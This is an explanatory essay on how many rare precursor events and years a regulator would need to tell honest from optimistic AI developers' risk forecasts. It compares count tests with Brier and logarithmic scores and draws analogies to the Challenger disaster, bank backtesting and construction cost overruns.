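# How long it takes to tell honest from optimistic AI risk forecasts when events are rare

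## Developers' risk forecasts and what it takes to judge them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some proposals would have these companies, or evaluators placed inside them, state in advance how likely dangerous events are, so that a regulator can act on the stated probabilities. Outsiders then need a way to check whether these probabilities are too low.

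Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of a serious security breach this year, but one reports 5% and the other reports 1%. If neither has a breach, that is poor evidence about which forecast was right, because a developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a breach if its risk is 5% and a 99% chance if its risk is 1%. The developer that reported 1% even looks slightly better, because it put more probability on what happened. Over enough forecasts, breaches will happen more often than the 1% figure predicts, but with few developers and few events a year, this can take many years to show.

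This difficulty predates AI. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, no practical number of flights could have confirmed it, because the record would have shown only successes. But if the risk was larger, Feynman argued, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, and standard statistical methods could use them to estimate the risk. The shuttle's booster seals had shown erosion on earlier flights. Officials noted that the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed, and called this a safety factor of three. That interpretation would have been harder to defend if they had written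 down a probability before the flight.

Precursor events, such as seal erosion, are milder and more frequent than the catastrophe they relate to, and are defined well enough for someone to judge whether they happened. The idea here is to score developers on such events.

### Abaluck's proposal

The best-known risk figures from people at AI developers cannot be scored for accuracy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk for a risk as high as 20%, but neither figure is tied to an event that a judge could rule on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more definite forecast in a statement quoted in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade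 at more than 10%. That forecast specifies an event and a time horizon, but nothing that happens often enough to check it against. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that such assessments have little empirical evidence behind them and that experts often fall back on their best guesses.

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed a way to produce risk forecasts that a regulator could use, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. Many existing safety policies take effect once a model has shown a dangerous capability, but Abaluck argues that the dangerous transition may already have happened by then. Under the proposal, a government agency or an outside contractor would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate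 the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

Nobody can check a forecast of a biological disaster against a record of such disasters. Abaluck therefore has the same models forecast "validation events" that resolve more often, such as model release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores, security incidents short of disaster, and signs that a model can replicate itself. Each forecast would be as exact as a contract on the prediction markets Polymarket or Kalshi, specifying the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the model's causal role. In the worked example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced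 biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor.

In this scheme, automated evaluators make the forecasts rather than developers, who in Abaluck's view have too little incentive to reduce the risk. An earlier insurance proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would charge developers a risk-priced fee for each large training run and estimate the risk partly by surveying them. It acknowledges that they have a reason to underreport, so it proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. This method does not require any event to happen. The alternative is to score forecasts against events, and the arithmetic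 is the same whether the forecaster is an evaluator or a developer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that a forecaster with an excellent record on elections earns no credence for a sudden announcement that aliens are about to land, and that AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. This is a strong objection to trusting a developer because of its good record, since the developer could state honest figures for security incidents and optimistic ones for catastrophes, and counting incidents would not reveal this. The objection has less force when the record is bad, because a developer that understates the risks outsiders can check has given them a reason to doubt its figures for the risks they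 can't.

### Questions and reporters

A precursor event can test forecasters only if it is frequent and someone can rule on whether it happened. Both conditions can be hard to meet. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Such an event is far milder than the survey's main catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, but still much too infrequent to test forecasters within a few years. The survey also asked when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released,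 so the order did not meet the criterion and the question stayed open.

Outsiders may also never hear of an event. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in US law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused harm. A scheme for scoring forecasts would need its own reporting rules or, as in Abaluck's plan, direct access.

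An own-incident question is about an event at one developer, so each developer has its own outcomes. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked members of the forecasting site Metaculus, not the companies themselves, whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each pause a model before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities. The outcome for each company was "No". A common question is about one event in the world that every developer forecasts, such as a cyberattack above a given size. Five developers answering it produce five forecasts but only one outcome.

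An honest reporter is a developer that states its true best estimate, which in the simplest case equals the true probability. An optimistic reporter always states the true probability divided by an optimism factor k, where k is greater than 1. With k = 3, it states 2% when the true probability is 6%. The developer that reported 1% in the opening example has k = 5. Calling a developer "optimistic" doesn't imply deceit, since a sincere but mistaken developer can report the same figures as a deceitful one.

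### Two scores, and why honesty pays on average

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. For the developer that reported 1%, a year without the event gives a Brier score of 0.01² = 0.0001 and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.99 = 0.010. The table shows the other cases and the average score when the true risk is 5%.

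| | Reports 5% | Reports 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no breach | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score, breach | 0.9025 | 0.9801 |
| Brier score, average | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |
| Logarithmic score, no breach | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic score, breach | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic score, average | 0.199 | 0.240 |

The developer that reported 1% has the better score in 95 years out of 100 but a worse score on average, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. If the true probability is p and the developer states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. The expected logarithmic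 score, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), falls as q rises towards p and increases beyond it, so its minimum is also at q = p.

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best score on average, but this encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares solely about the expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the quadratic rule, whose family includes the Brier score, as a common example of a rule that may not be proper when the forecaster is risk-averse and the score is paid out in money. Regulation can give developers a more direct reason to understate risk. If a high forecast can trigger a pause, a developer may accept a slightly worse score in order to report a lower risk.

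Scores also depend on chance. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, stress that a score computed from any finite set of outcomes can be far from its average, so the worse forecast can come out ahead. Any verdict on a developer therefore needs two error figures. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a developer whose figures are right fails the test. The power is the chance that a developer whose figures are wrong by a given factor fails it. The crudest test of the developer that reported 1% is to fail it if the breach happens. If 1% was right, the false-alarm rate is 1%. If the true figure was 5%, the power is 5%, so the optimistic developer passes 19 times in 20.

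Banks face the same issue when supervisors compare their stated market risks with their actual losses, which is called backtesting. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, warn that a bank "passes" whenever the data fail to refute its risk model, which does not show that the model is correct. Showing that would require controlling the test's power, which they consider virtually impossible because a model can be wrong in too many ways. Naming a single factor k avoids part of this problem, because the test's power against a specific error, such as k = 3, can be calculated.

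### Refuting, ranking and measuring

Judging a developer's risk forecasts can mean testing whether events refute its stated figures, comparing its score with another developer's, or estimating the size of its bias. Nolde and Ziegel distinguish the first two as "traditional" and "comparative" backtests, and argue that traditional backtests are unsuited to comparing forecasters.

One example, adapted from Serafini and colleagues, shows how much the answers can differ on the same data. They compare two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 small cells of space, time and magnitude. One forecast gives every cell a probability of 0.001, and the other gives a third of that. Here the higher forecast represents the honest reporter, and the lower one represents an optimistic reporter with k = 3. The true probabilities add up to 10 expected events, while the optimistic reporter's add up to 3.3. The power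 figures and the range for the bias that follow come from a worked calculation that assumes independent events.

The optimistic figures imply an expected total of 3.3 events, so a count well above that would be evidence against them. A test that rejects them at eight or more events has a false-alarm rate of about 2% and a power of about 78%.

Ranking the two reporters takes more evidence than showing that the true total exceeds 3.3, because the events must show that the total is closer to 10 than to 3.3. Serafini and colleagues put a confidence interval around the difference in scores and prefer a forecast only if the whole interval favors it. With either the Brier or the logarithmic score, they need more than 12 events to prefer the honest forecast and fewer than 2 to prefer the optimistic one. For counts in between, they report no preference and treat this as a proper result, meaning that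 the forecasts perform alike or there are too few data. With 10 expected events, the chance of seeing more than 12 is only about 21%.

This comparison is also the favourable case, because both forecasts cover the same cells. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, and that condition fails when each developer forecasts its own incidents. An honest developer with a true risk of 10% per question has an average Brier score of 0.09. An optimistic developer with a true risk of 2% and k = 3 scores far better, at about 0.02, only because its true risk is lower.

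Measuring the bias is the most demanding of the three. The natural estimate of k is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the developer's reported probabilities. If 10 events occur against a reported total of 3.3, the ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 5.5. This is enough to reject the developer's figures, but not to tell whether it understated its risks mildly or fivefold. Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect, as the American Statistical Association notes in a list of principles reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Estimating k to within about 20% would take around 100 events.

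## How many events, and how many years, a test needs

A regulator can check a developer's figures by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of events that occurred. A developer that answers ten questions a year about its own incidents and gives each event a 2% chance is forecasting 0.2 events a year, or one event every five years. If three events occur in five years, the figures look too low, but chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time even if the figures were right. The number of events needed to rule out chance depends on how much the developer understates its risk and how often the regulator is willing to be wrong.

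### The count test

When events are independent and individually unlikely, the number that occur approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly n events is e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!, where λ is the expected number of events. The questions can have different probabilities because the formula uses only their sum. *Approximating dependent rare events* (Chen and Röllin, 2013) reviews limits on the error of this approximation. When λ is at least 1, the error in any Poisson probability is at most the sum of the questions' squared probabilities divided by λ. If every question has a true probability of 5%, that limit is 5 percentage points, however many questions there are. The actual error is usually much smaller.

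The regulator adds up the probabilities the developer stated to get the reported total. It then finds the smallest count that the number of events would reach at most 5% of the time if that total were right. The developer fails if the actual number of events reaches that count. The test's power is how often the number of events would reach the same count if the true risk were k times higher.

For example, a developer with k = 3 might answer 180 questions, each with a true probability of 5%, and report 1.67% for each. Its forecasts add up to 3 events, but the true expected number is 9. If 3 were right, there would be an 8.4% chance of six or more events, which is too high for six to count as a failure. The chance of seven or more would be 3.4%, so the developer fails if at least seven events occur. With 9 expected events, the chance of that is 79%, and reaching 80% power takes 9.1 expected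 events. An exact calculation for the 180 questions, without the Poisson approximation, gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and a power of 80.0%.

The table below repeats the calculation for other optimism factors, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of 80%. The last column is for a developer that answers ten questions a year, each with a true probability of 5%, which gives 0.5 expected events a year.

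| Optimism factor (k) | Developer fails at | Reported total | Expected events needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 events | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 events | 1.1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 events | 3.0 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 events | 9.1 | 18.1 | 36 |

Epidemiologists have long used this test to judge whether a group of people has more deaths than national or local rates predict. *Design Considerations*, Breslow and Day's chapter on planning such studies, tabulates how high the true risk must be, relative to those rates, for the test to have 80% power. The risk must be 5.52 times as high if the rates predict 1 death, 3.03 times if they predict 3, and 2.01 times if they predict 9. The predicted deaths correspond to the developer's reported total, so multiplying each by its ratio gives 5.5, 9.1 and 18.1 true expected events, as in the table.

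Backtests of banks' risk models use a similar count. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) found in simulations that the test's power ranged from 5% to 82%, depending on what was wrong with the bank's model.

Breslow and Day also give a shortcut for estimating how many events a test needs. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the count's average. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the square roots of the true and reported expected totals must therefore differ by about 1.24. If the true total is k times the reported one, the test needs roughly 1.55k / (√k − 1)² expected events. That is 18 events for k = 2, 46 for k = 1.5 and about 200 for k = 1.2. At 0.5 expected events a year, the last two would take 92 and about 400 years. In practice, counting rare events can identify only developers that severely understate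 their risks.

Power can fall as the number of expected events rises, because the failing count has to be a whole number. For k = 10, going from 3.5 to 3.6 expected events raises the failing count from two to three and lowers the power from 86% to 70%. For the same reason, the earthquake example had a power of only 78% with 10 expected events, although 9.1 are enough for 80%. The table gives the number of expected events at which power first reaches 80%.

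### What a developer's first years can show

The years in the table start when a developer begins to publish its probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) reviewed 12 companies and found that none published probability or severity scores for their risk models.

The next table shows what a regulator can learn before the 18 or 36 years are up. It gives the chance that an optimistic developer fails a single test at the end of each period, again assuming 0.5 expected events a year and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

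| Optimism factor (k) | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 71% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 46% | 73% | 93% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 56% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 24% | 38% | 54% |

In the first year, only the developer with k = 10 can fail after a single event. Its reported total is 0.05, so if its figures were right, the chance of at least one event would be just under 5%. The other developers fail only if at least two events occur, which has a 9% chance when 0.5 events are expected.

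These figures are for one test on a date fixed in advance. If the regulator instead tests every year and acts on the first failure, it will catch optimistic developers sooner, but it will also fail more than 5% of the developers whose forecasts are right.

The most likely first-year result is no events at all, which has a chance of e^(−0.5), or 61%, when 0.5 events are expected. A developer with k = 3 reports a total of 0.17 expected events, which implies an 85% chance of a year with no events. Such a year is therefore evidence for the optimistic figures, but only by a factor of 1.4. If the true risk is 5% per question, the chance of no events is 37% over two years and 8% over five. It falls to 5% after six years, when the regulator could start to argue that 5% per question was too high.

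### More events, or looser standards

The waiting time is inversely proportional to the event rate. With 2 expected events a year instead of 0.5, the test would expose a developer with k = 3 in about 4.5 years and one with k = 2 in 9. With 0.1 expected events a year, it would take about 90 and 180 years.

The regulator can also accept more errors. This table shows the years needed under different standards, at 0.5 expected events a year.

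| False-alarm rate (at most) | Power | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74 | 36 | 21 | 13 |
| 5% | 80% | 36 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 80% | 27 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5% | 50% | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the wait for k = 3 from 18 years to 9. But if the regulator tests five developers whose figures are all correct, the chance that at least one fails rises from at most 23% to as much as 67%. A 20% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if failure leads to an audit of the developer's forecasting, but much less so if it leads to a fine or a pause. A regulator that already has reasons to distrust a developer can also act on weaker evidence from the count.

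Even the loosest of these standards takes 15 years or more to meet when k = 2. Cutting that to a few years would require more events.

### Why the number of questions can mislead

For ordinary forecasting questions, the number of questions is a reasonable guide to how much evidence a test provides. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) designed a contest in which AI systems forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They calculate that about 350 resolved questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose average Brier score beats the market's by 0.02, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01.

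When events are rare, the amount of evidence in 350 questions depends heavily on how rare they are. If each event has a true probability of 5%, the expected number of events is 17.5, which is almost enough to expose a developer with k = 2. At 0.1% each, the expected number is 0.35, and there is only a 30% chance of seeing any events at all.

Nearly all the evidence against an optimistic developer comes from the events that happen. If the true probability is three times the stated one (k = 3), each event is strong evidence of the gap, because it was three times as likely under the true probability, while a question without an event barely separates the two. So 180 questions at 5%, 900 at 1% and 9,000 at 0.1% all test a developer about equally well, because each set has 9 expected events. Brier and logarithmic scores rely on the same few events, so changing the score doesn't make up for how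 few there are.

When events are common, each expected event gives the test slightly more power. Eighteen questions with a true probability of 50% also have 9 expected events, and a developer with k = 3 would state 16.7% for each. The developer would again fail at seven events, but the test's power would be 88%, because the number of events varies less than a Poisson count would. A regulator choosing questions should therefore look for precursor events that happen fairly often, rather than add more questions about very rare ones. However, the most common incidents may have the least to do with a catastrophe.

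### When honest developers are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the honest reporter knows the true probabilities and that events are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Breslow and Day warn that many datasets vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which makes any statement of power less precise. In a credit-rating example from Tasche (2006), *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a bank forecasts 10 defaults and 19 occur. The chance of this is 0.7% if borrowers default independently, but 11.1% if their fortunes are slightly correlated.

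An honest developer's own uncertainty has a similar effect. Unrelated errors in its risk estimates largely cancel in the total, but errors that affect every question, such as a wrong belief about how capable attackers are, do not. Suppose a developer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2.5% on every question or 7.5% on every question. Its honest best estimate is 5%, and over 18 years its forecasts add up to 9 expected events, so it fails if 15 or more events occur. If the true risk were 5%, it would fail 4% of the time. But it fails 38% of the time if the true risk is 7.5%, and almost never if it is 2.5%. Overall, this honest developer has a 19% chance of failing.

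The regulator could allow for this by failing a developer only when the events show that the true risk is more than 1.5 times the stated risk. That protects most honest developers but makes optimistic ones harder to catch. With k = 3, a developer's true risk is only twice the allowed limit, so exposing it takes 18 expected events, the same as for k = 2 in the original test, and the wait doubles to 36 years.

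### Risks that change

AI developers release new models every few months, so the risk of a security breach or a dangerous malfunction is unlikely to stay the same for 18 years. A changing risk does not by itself invalidate the test, because the regulator compares the total number of events with the total the developer forecast. The true probability can be 2% this year and 10% in three years, as long as the developer's forecasts change with it.

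A developer's bias may also change over time. Suppose a developer reports accurately for ten years and then, under new management or commercial pressure, adopts k = 3 for the next ten. Over the whole 20 years, the reported total is 6.7 events and the expected number is 10, so the chance of exposing the developer is 30%. If the regulator knew when the change happened and tested only the second decade, the chance would be 56%. But a regulator that routinely tests only recent years has fewer events to work with, and on a five-year record its chance of exposing a developer with k = 3 is 24%.

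Rapid change can also make an honest developer look optimistic. Tasche distinguishes estimates of default risk that reflect the current state of the economy from estimates averaged over a whole economic cycle. During a recession, even a good long-run average will be too low for most borrowers at once. A developer that bases its forecasts on past incident rates would make a similar mistake whenever risk is rising. If the risk doubles every year and the developer's figures are always a year behind, it will unintentionally report half the true risk (k = 2) for as long as the growth continues.

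### Forecasts that prevent events

A developer that forecasts a breach can try to stop it. If it honestly puts the risk at 5% per question, then fixes enough weaknesses to bring the risk down to 2%, its forecasts will look too pessimistic. Abaluck writes that developers changing their behavior to lower catastrophic risk would be "precisely the intended response" to regulation based on forecasts. Although this response improves safety, it makes the test weaker by removing events that the regulator needs to count.

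Preventing incidents can also hide optimism. If a developer states a third of the risk its plans carry, then quietly prevents two thirds of the incidents those plans would have caused, the number of events will match its forecasts and it will pass the test as often as an honest developer. But those forecasts would have misled a regulator deciding whether to approve the original plans.

Abaluck's condition that the developer carries on as planned partly deals with this, because the regulator can leave a question out of the record if the plans change. But leaving out questions also reduces the number of expected events. If it halves that number, exposing a developer with k = 3 takes 36 years instead of 18. The regulator would also need clear rules for what counts as a change of plan. Otherwise, a developer that sees an incident coming could change its plans slightly and ask the regulator to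 drop the question.

### Bias and intent

Suppose two developers each face a true risk of 5% but report 1.67%, one because its staff overlooked a whole class of attacks and the other because it knows the true figure and wants to avoid a pause. The chance of a given record depends on the true risk, and the verdict on that record depends on the reported figure. Since the two developers share both numbers, they will fail the test equally often and earn the same scores on average, and no amount of further data of this kind will distinguish them.

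Research on construction costs has the same problem, even with far more data. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, group the causes of forecasting errors into honest mistakes, deception and bad luck. A count of events can make bad luck an unlikely explanation, but honest mistakes and deception both remain possible. Honest mistakes can be large even when the forecaster has little to gain from them. In an experiment they describe, psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted.

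*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) goes further and argues from the record that forecasters were deceitful. Of the 258 transport projects it covers, 86% cost more than forecast, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. That is overwhelming evidence of bias, but the case for lying rests on two further arguments. Forecasters had strong incentives to make projects look cheap, and their estimates did not improve over 70 years, whereas people making honest mistakes should have learned from them.

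The second argument would be much weaker for AI developers. A road builder finds out the cost of every project, but a developer with 0.5 expected events a year learns about its own bias from the same sparse record as the regulator. With k = 3, it would see about five events in ten years where it had forecast 1.7. If it hasn't corrected its forecasts by then, it may just have had little data to learn from.

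A biased record may not mean that the forecasting was biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that selection alone can produce the pattern in the construction data. If planners tend to build the projects that look cheap, they will disproportionately build those whose costs they underestimated, even if their estimates are right on average across all proposals.

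The same could happen with AI models. Suppose every model a developer trains carries a 5% risk of a certain incident, and its safety team, which can't measure this exactly, estimates 2.5% for half of them and 7.5% for the rest. If the developer releases only the models rated 2.5%, and the regulator scores only released models, the record will show k = 2, even though the team's estimates were right on average and nobody lied. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting forecasts for every model before the developer decides which to release, although it would still have no outcomes for the unreleased models.

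The direct evidence of deliberate understatement in construction came from asking people. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites two studies in which forecasters talked about it. In one, based on interviews with British officials, planners and consultants, experienced professionals described holding back what they knew about the real costs because of pressure to secure funding. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be internal estimates that differ from the published ones, as the shuttle engineers' figures differed from their managers'. Interviews or documents could reveal such a difference in the first year, before any event had occurred.

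## Brier and logarithmic scores on rare events

A regulator could compare developers' Brier or logarithmic scores instead of counting events. This would add no evidence, but the two scores weight questions about rare events very differently, and they differ even more when the forecast probability is close to zero.

### The expected gap

If the true probability is p and a developer states q, its average Brier score is worse than an honest reporter's by (p − q)². Under the logarithmic score, the average gap is

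p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The expected loss in logarithmic score from stating the wrong probability is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a stated distribution is from the true one. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that it is not a true distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. Stating 1% when the truth is 5% lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.041, while stating 5% when the truth is 1% lowers it by 0.025. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0016 in both cases.

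An optimistic reporter states q = p/k. The Brier gap is then p²(1 − 1/k)², and for rare events the logarithmic gap is close to p(ln k − 1 + 1/k). If events become ten times rarer, the Brier gap per question shrinks by a factor of 100, while the logarithmic gap shrinks by a factor of ten. Asking ten times as many questions restores the total logarithmic gap, but the total Brier gap is still only a tenth of its earlier size. With k = 3, the logarithmic gap is about 0.43 per expected event, however rare the events are.

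A small gap is not necessarily hard to detect, because the chance variation in the scores shrinks as well.

### When every question has the same probability

Suppose N questions all have the same true probability p, and n of the events happen. The honest reporter's lead is the optimistic reporter's total score minus its own. Under Brier, this works out as

(p − q) × (2n − N(p + q)),

and under the logarithmic score as

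n ln(p/q) − (N − n) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Both leads rise linearly with n and depend on nothing else about the outcomes. Serafini and colleagues therefore call the event count "sufficient", the statistical term for a number that contains all the relevant information in the data.

In the earlier example of 180 questions with a true probability of 5% and k = 3, the developer failed at seven events. At that count, the honest reporter leads by 0.067 on the Brier score and 1.72 on the logarithmic score. A regulator that used either lead as its threshold for failing would fail the same developers as one that used a threshold of seven events, so the choice of score makes no difference here once the regulator has set the false-alarm rate properly.

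The choice of score does matter if the regulator skips that step and favors whichever reporter has the better score. The honest reporter then wins only if the number of events exceeds a break-even count. Under Brier, this count is halfway between the two reported totals. Under the logarithmic score, it is approximately the difference between the totals divided by ln k, which is always lower than the Brier count. The table shows the break-even counts when the true probabilities add up to 10 events.

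| Optimism factor (k) | Break-even count, Brier | Break-even count, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

When few events are expected, a small difference in the break-even count can greatly change how often the honest reporter wins. With 2 expected events and k = 10, the break-even count is 1.1 under Brier and 0.8 under the logarithmic score. The honest reporter therefore needs at least two events to win under Brier, which happens 59% of the time, but only one under the logarithmic score, which happens 86% of the time.

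The lower bar also makes a developer whose low figures were right more likely to lose, which weakens the case for the logarithmic score. If the true expected number of events was 0.2, as the developer stated, it would lose to the higher forecast 18% of the time under the logarithmic score, against 2% under Brier. The regulator could make the same trade-off by lowering the failing count from two events to one.

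### When probabilities differ

On ordinary questions, the choice of score rarely changes a ranking. Bickel re-scored five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. Their rankings under quadratic scoring, the family that includes Brier, correlated at 0.991 with their rankings under logarithmic scoring.

The Brier score gives less weight to optimism about rare events than the logarithmic score does. Suppose a developer reports half the true probability (k = 2) on one question where it is 50% and on fifty where it is 1%. The single question and the fifty rare-event questions each have 0.5 expected events, but the fifty account for about 2% of the expected Brier gap and 40% of the expected logarithmic gap.

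The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Developer A states 46% on the common question and the correct probability on all fifty rare ones. Developer B states the correct probability on the common question but half the correct probability on each rare one. On average, A does worse under the Brier score, losing 0.0016 while B loses 0.00125. Under the logarithmic score, A loses 0.003 and B loses 0.097, about thirty times as much. The precursor events most like a catastrophe will often be the rarest, so a Brier average over all questions could hide optimism about the events that matter most.

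The weighting also affects a test's power. Suppose a developer with k = 3 forecasts 45 questions with a true probability of 10% and 900 with a true probability of 0.5%, so each group has 4.5 expected events. In the Brier lead, each event counts in proportion to its probability, so one event from the first group counts as much as twenty from the second. In the logarithmic lead, events from the two groups count almost equally. If events are independent and the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a test based on the Brier lead has a power of about 65%, compared with 79% for a test based on either the logarithmic lead or a simple count of events.

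*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the general reason for this. The logarithmic lead is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under one set of forecasts than under the other. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified sets of probabilities has more power than one based on this ratio. Bickel adds that the logarithmic score is the only rule consistent with using such ratios to decide how much to trust different forecasters.

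The theorem assumes that one of the two sets of figures is exactly right. That assumption fails if a developer's bias varies from question to question, although Lerch and colleagues note that small departures from it reduce power only slightly.

### The earthquake comparison

Serafini and colleagues also calculated how often their method would favor one forecast over the other in the 10,000-cell earthquake example. If the higher forecast is true, so that 10 events are expected, the method favors it 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the logarithmic score. It favors the wrong forecast only 0.05% of the time, so by far the most common result is that it favors neither. If the lower forecast is true, the method favors it about 15% of the time under either score.

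A single event accounts for the difference between 21% and 30%. The whole 95% confidence interval has to lie on one side of the break-even count, which is 6.7 for Brier and 6.1 for the logarithmic score. With 12 events, the interval for the expected number starts at about 6.2, which is enough for the logarithmic score but not for Brier, which needs 13. (The paper's discussion gives the Brier threshold for both scores, but its tabulated results show the difference.)

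Both percentages are far below the 78% power of testing the optimistic reporter's own figures on the same data. Each method allows an error rate of roughly 2.5% in the direction that matters, so the standards of proof are about the same. But rejecting the optimistic figures requires only evidence that the true total is above 3.3, while preferring the honest forecast requires evidence that it is above 6.1 or 6.7.

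Eight events are enough to reject the optimistic figures, and are about 8 times as probable under the honest figures as under the optimistic ones. Twelve events are about 680 times as probable under the honest figures. If a regulator knew that one of the two forecasts was exactly right, waiting for twelve events would be far too cautious. The comparison requires twelve because it allows for the true rate to be anywhere between the two forecasts.

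This caution means waiting for more events. For an 80% chance of preferring the honest forecast when k = 3, the interval method needs roughly 60 expected events under the Brier score and 40 under the logarithmic score, while an equally strict test of the optimistic figures needs about 10. At 0.5 expected events a year, these would take about 120, 80 and 20 years. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing such calculations before looking at any outcomes, to see whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts at all. A regulator that only wants to know whether a developer's figures are too low should test those figures directly.

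### Reports near zero

The next table shows the expected loss from different errors, relative to honest reporting, when the true probability is 1%. Each figure covers 100 questions, in which one event is expected.

| Stated probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 1.41 |
| 0.33% | 0.004 | 0.43 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.040 | 0.92 |
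| 10% | 0.810 | 7.13 |

A developer that declares the event impossible gets the same expected Brier score as one that states twice the true risk, and a better score than one that states anything higher. Serafini and colleagues show that this holds for any true probability below 50%. In a forecast for Italy with realistic, varying probabilities, they also found that dividing every probability by 1,000 gave a better expected Brier score than multiplying them all by four. Under the logarithmic score, multiplying by four did better.

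Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the score because it can favor a forecast that rules out a possible event. In his example, an event has a 10% chance, one forecast says 0% and the other says 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better Brier score on average. He concedes that his objection rests on intuition, not mathematical proof.

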